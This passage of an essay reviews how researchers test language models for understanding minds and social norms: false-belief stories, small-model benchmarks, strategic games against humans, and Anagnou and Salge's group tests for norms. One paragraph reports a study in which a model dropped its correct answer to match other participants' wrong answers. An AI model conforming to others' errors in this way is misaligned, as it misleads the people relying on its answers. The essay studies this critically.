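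Claude's mistakes without reasoning were more revealing. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself, noting that Jake had packed the box and written the label himself. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, and probably doesn't give them a new kind of understanding. This example fits that conclusion, but 14 stories are too few to show that it holds in general.

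New stories also don't stay new, because a company can train its next model on any failure that becomes public. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" the test, and compare it to a program that adds each multiplication problem it gets wrong to a table of answers. The program's score rises steadily, but it never learns to multiply. They advise testing openly available models whose weights don't change. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends wording each question in several ways. A model that answers only one version correctly has probably retrieved the answer from its training text. The paper also rejects single-question measures as indefensible.

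### Do the scores reflect one ability?

If a model passes a fair, unfamiliar version of a child's task, we need some reason to think the score reflects more than skill at that task before we can say the model has the ability the task is meant to measure. If children who pass one test of false beliefs tend to pass others, it is reasonable to attribute their scores to a single ability. Among models, passing one test might not predict passing the others.

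*BABYREASONINGBENCH* (Dhole, 2026) turns 19 kinds of child task into multiple-choice questions, with 11 questions for each. Dhole reports that most of these tasks are trivial for the best models once they are put into text. He therefore tested two small models, one trained on 10 million words and the other on 100 million, which is roughly as much language as a child might hear. Their training text included transcripts of speech to children. Using these models makes the comparison with children fairer, because they have been trained on far less text that they could have memorized.

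The two models averaged 52.15 and 53.59 per cent, so ten times as much text made almost no difference overall. Their scores on individual tasks varied widely. The table shows the four tasks about false beliefs and one about working out causes.

| Task | Model trained on 10 million words | Model trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Someone moves an object while its owner is away | 4 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
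| The same idea with Sally and Anne | 7 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Mixed stories about false beliefs | 7 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Text version of an infant looking-time task | 9 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| Working out which things cause which | 9 of 11 | 2 of 11 |

The smaller model's scores in the first four rows ranged from 4 to 9. If one ability produced them, they should have been similar, although with only 11 questions a gap that large can arise by chance. The fall from 9 to 2 in the last row is harder to attribute to chance. Dhole concludes that the models' grasp of beliefs is fragile and depends on the format. We can't infer much about the best models from these results, but they show why an average score can be misleading.

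Written questions also don't test whether a model can adapt to an actual partner, as a newcomer must. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Riemer and colleagues that distinguishes this ability from predicting what a character will do. Models that are good at predicting are not always good at adapting.

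*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptation in 251 people and 2,099 AI agents, which were separate runs of a few models, using two games. The paper uses "mentalization" to mean inferring what others believe and intend and using this to guide one's own choices. In the first game, the player was an employee who chose in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a program that tried to predict the player's choices, so the player had to anticipate its predictions. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. In the second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three types of opponent. Its scores rose as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people's scores fell slightly.

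The researchers then fitted mathematical models of different strategies to the choices, to see whether GPT-5 and people played in the same way. In the first game, the strategy that fitted both best was to track the opponent's choices and also consider how one's own choices shape what the opponent expects. But simulations of this strategy matched how often people switched between working and shirking (48 per cent simulated, 46 per cent observed) more closely than how often GPT-5 did (43 per cent simulated, 53 per cent observed). In the second game, different strategies fitted people and GPT-5 best. This difference is not clear-cut, because the strategy that fitted people best fitted GPT-5's choices about as well as GPT-5's own best-fitting strategy before the researchers penalised it for being more complex.

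The study also shows why methods for validating human tests may not work on models. People who gave more weight to their own influence on the opponent switched more often and earned more, which is good evidence that this weight measures something real. In the AI groups these links were weaker and only partial. Correlations across individuals depend on differences between them, and Sohail and colleagues attribute the weaker links to the agents being too alike, since all the agents in a group were the same model with the same prompt. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) suggests checking instead whether the relationships between psychological traits in models' answers match those in people's answers.

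The comparison was somewhat unfair to people, who had to remember earlier rounds, while the models received a list of the last ten. It also tests the ability to outguess someone, which is only part of what norms require. The ideal player in the first game works only when the employer is about to inspect, like the care worker who follows a custom only in front of the manager.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters how a model produces its behavior. De Haan and colleagues treat acting as if one has a skill as equivalent to having it. Hu and colleagues prefer to ask whether models use the same computation as people, because nobody can test every situation that requires understanding someone else. The process matters most when an AI is new to a group, because nobody has tested it on the norms it will encounter there, though a process very different from a human's could still work well.

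### Norms that do not need a human mind

A test built for children can also miss norms that groups of AI agents sustain without human-like psychology. To detect these norms, Anagnou and Salge define a norm by how a group behaves and propose three tests that anyone can run on any group of interacting agents.

The first test is for regularity: do the agents become more alike in some behaviour over time? If not, there is nothing to explain.

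The second test is for social maintenance. The researcher removes the agents' means of rewarding or punishing each other and checks whether the regularity disappears. If it does, their reactions were keeping it going. By contrast, animals in a dry landscape may all drink at the same pool, but they would do so even if none cared what the others did. A regularity that persists can still count if the same community enforced it earlier, since people may go on following a rule after enforcement stops.

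The third test is whether the group could have settled on several different behaviours, known as multiple equilibria. The researcher runs the group many times from similar starting conditions and checks whether it settles on different behaviours. High-speed share trading fails this test. Firms that want to react first to price changes have cut a signal's round trip between Chicago and New York from 16 to 8.5 milliseconds. Rivals keep the race going, so it passes the second test, but every such market heads for the highest possible speed. In a survey of sharecropping in more than 300 Indian villages, by contrast, nearly everyone in a village divided the harvest on the same terms, but the terms differed even between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

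Anagnou and Salge apply the tests to two studies of language models. In one, a model was given a list of wrong answers, supposedly from other participants, and often changed its own correct answer to match them. The study fails the second test because the other participants were only lines of text and could not react to anything the model did. Anagnou and Salge suggest that what looks like a norm of conformity was the model reproducing a regularity that people had maintained among themselves, in the communities whose writing it learned from.

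The other study passes all three tests. Pairs from a group of 24 agents repeatedly chose one of ten names. Both agents gained 100 points if they chose the same name and lost 50 if they didn't. The group settled on one name, which differed between runs. A follow-up found that above a certain group size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. Such groups therefore don't pass the third test. The threshold varied from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

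These tests are useful because they can be applied without first deciding what goes on inside a model. But they do not pick out exactly what most people mean by a norm. In the naming game, a mismatch penalises the agent that used the group's usual name as much as the agent that did not, so the penalty is hardly a response to breaking a norm. The third test would also exclude any norm that all groups reach, which may include some moral norms. Anagnou and Salge want the test to capture the arbitrariness of norms, but arbitrariness is more typical of dress codes than of a rule against killing one's neighbours.

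The tests also apply to groups, so they can't show whether any particular member understands the norm. *NormGym* and *Reading the Room* instead test whether a newcomer can learn a norm that a group already has. An agent could help sustain a convention among copies of itself and still fail to learn another group's norms.

### What is worth keeping from the children's tests

Developmental psychology is still useful to AI researchers, often more for its methods than for its published tasks. Small children in a study may misunderstand questions, try to please, or give right answers for odd reasons, and psychologists have developed ways to detect all of these. Many AI benchmarks lack such safeguards.

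The simplest safeguard is a control question. Before asking where Sally will look for her sandwich, the experimenter asks where the sandwich really is. A child who gets this wrong has lost track of the story, so their answer about Sally can't show whether they understand what she believes. Kosoy and colleagues gave LaMDA a score of zero whenever it failed such a question.

Psychologists also use minimal pairs, which are two versions of a task that differ in only one respect. The popcorn bag makes a good pair if one version says that it is made of thick brown paper and the other that it is made of clear plastic. The stories are then about equally long and complicated, which answers much of the objection that altered stories are harder. A model that ignores the material and always says "chocolate" will get half of the answers right. But if it has to get both stories in a pair right to earn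 a point, it will score zero. A model that guesses at random between chocolate and popcorn will score

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

The best experiments on children's norms already have this form. In one, only the request changed, from daxing to finding a puzzle piece. Researchers could do the same with a robot, using a new word and new objects each time. The robot would have difficulty passing by remembering the original paper, because the right response depends on which request it hears.

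Finally, Tong and colleagues compared models with the order in which children usually acquire abilities, and found that the order was partly reversed in many models. GPT-5.1 scored 96 per cent on questions about people who hide their emotions, which children master fairly late, but only 62 per cent on questions about whether someone who has not seen something can know it, which children master earlier. Tong and colleagues think this shows that models learn about minds through patterns in language rather than through perception. This is probably part of the explanation, since people write a great deal about hidden feelings and seldom explain that you have to look in a box to know what is in it. But turning the tests into text may also have weakened the perception questions more than the emotion questions.

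If a five-year-old can tell when someone is hiding sadness, we can safely assume that the child also knows that people can't see through walls. A model may have the harder ability without the easier one, so researchers have to test the easy abilities separately. The same probably applies to norms. A model that can explain the etiquette of a state funeral may still not notice that everyone in the room has stopped talking.

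The four main kinds of test therefore support different conclusions.

| Kind of test | What a good score can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about familiar norms | The model knows what an existing community approves of | Whether it will act on this when nobody mentions the norm, or could learn a norm that nobody has written about |
| Child tasks turned into text | The model can draw the expected conclusion once someone has described the relevant facts | Whether it remembered the answer, or would have noticed those facts for itself |
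| Altered versions of child tasks | The model's answer depends on the details that ought to matter, especially if it gets both halves of a minimal pair right | Whether it uses the same process as a child, or would still succeed if the task were not in words |
| Interactive tests with new norms | The model can learn a norm from behaviour and sanctions in that setting, and follow it while pursuing a goal | Whether it would look for a norm without being told that there might be one, or keep to it when no sanction could follow |
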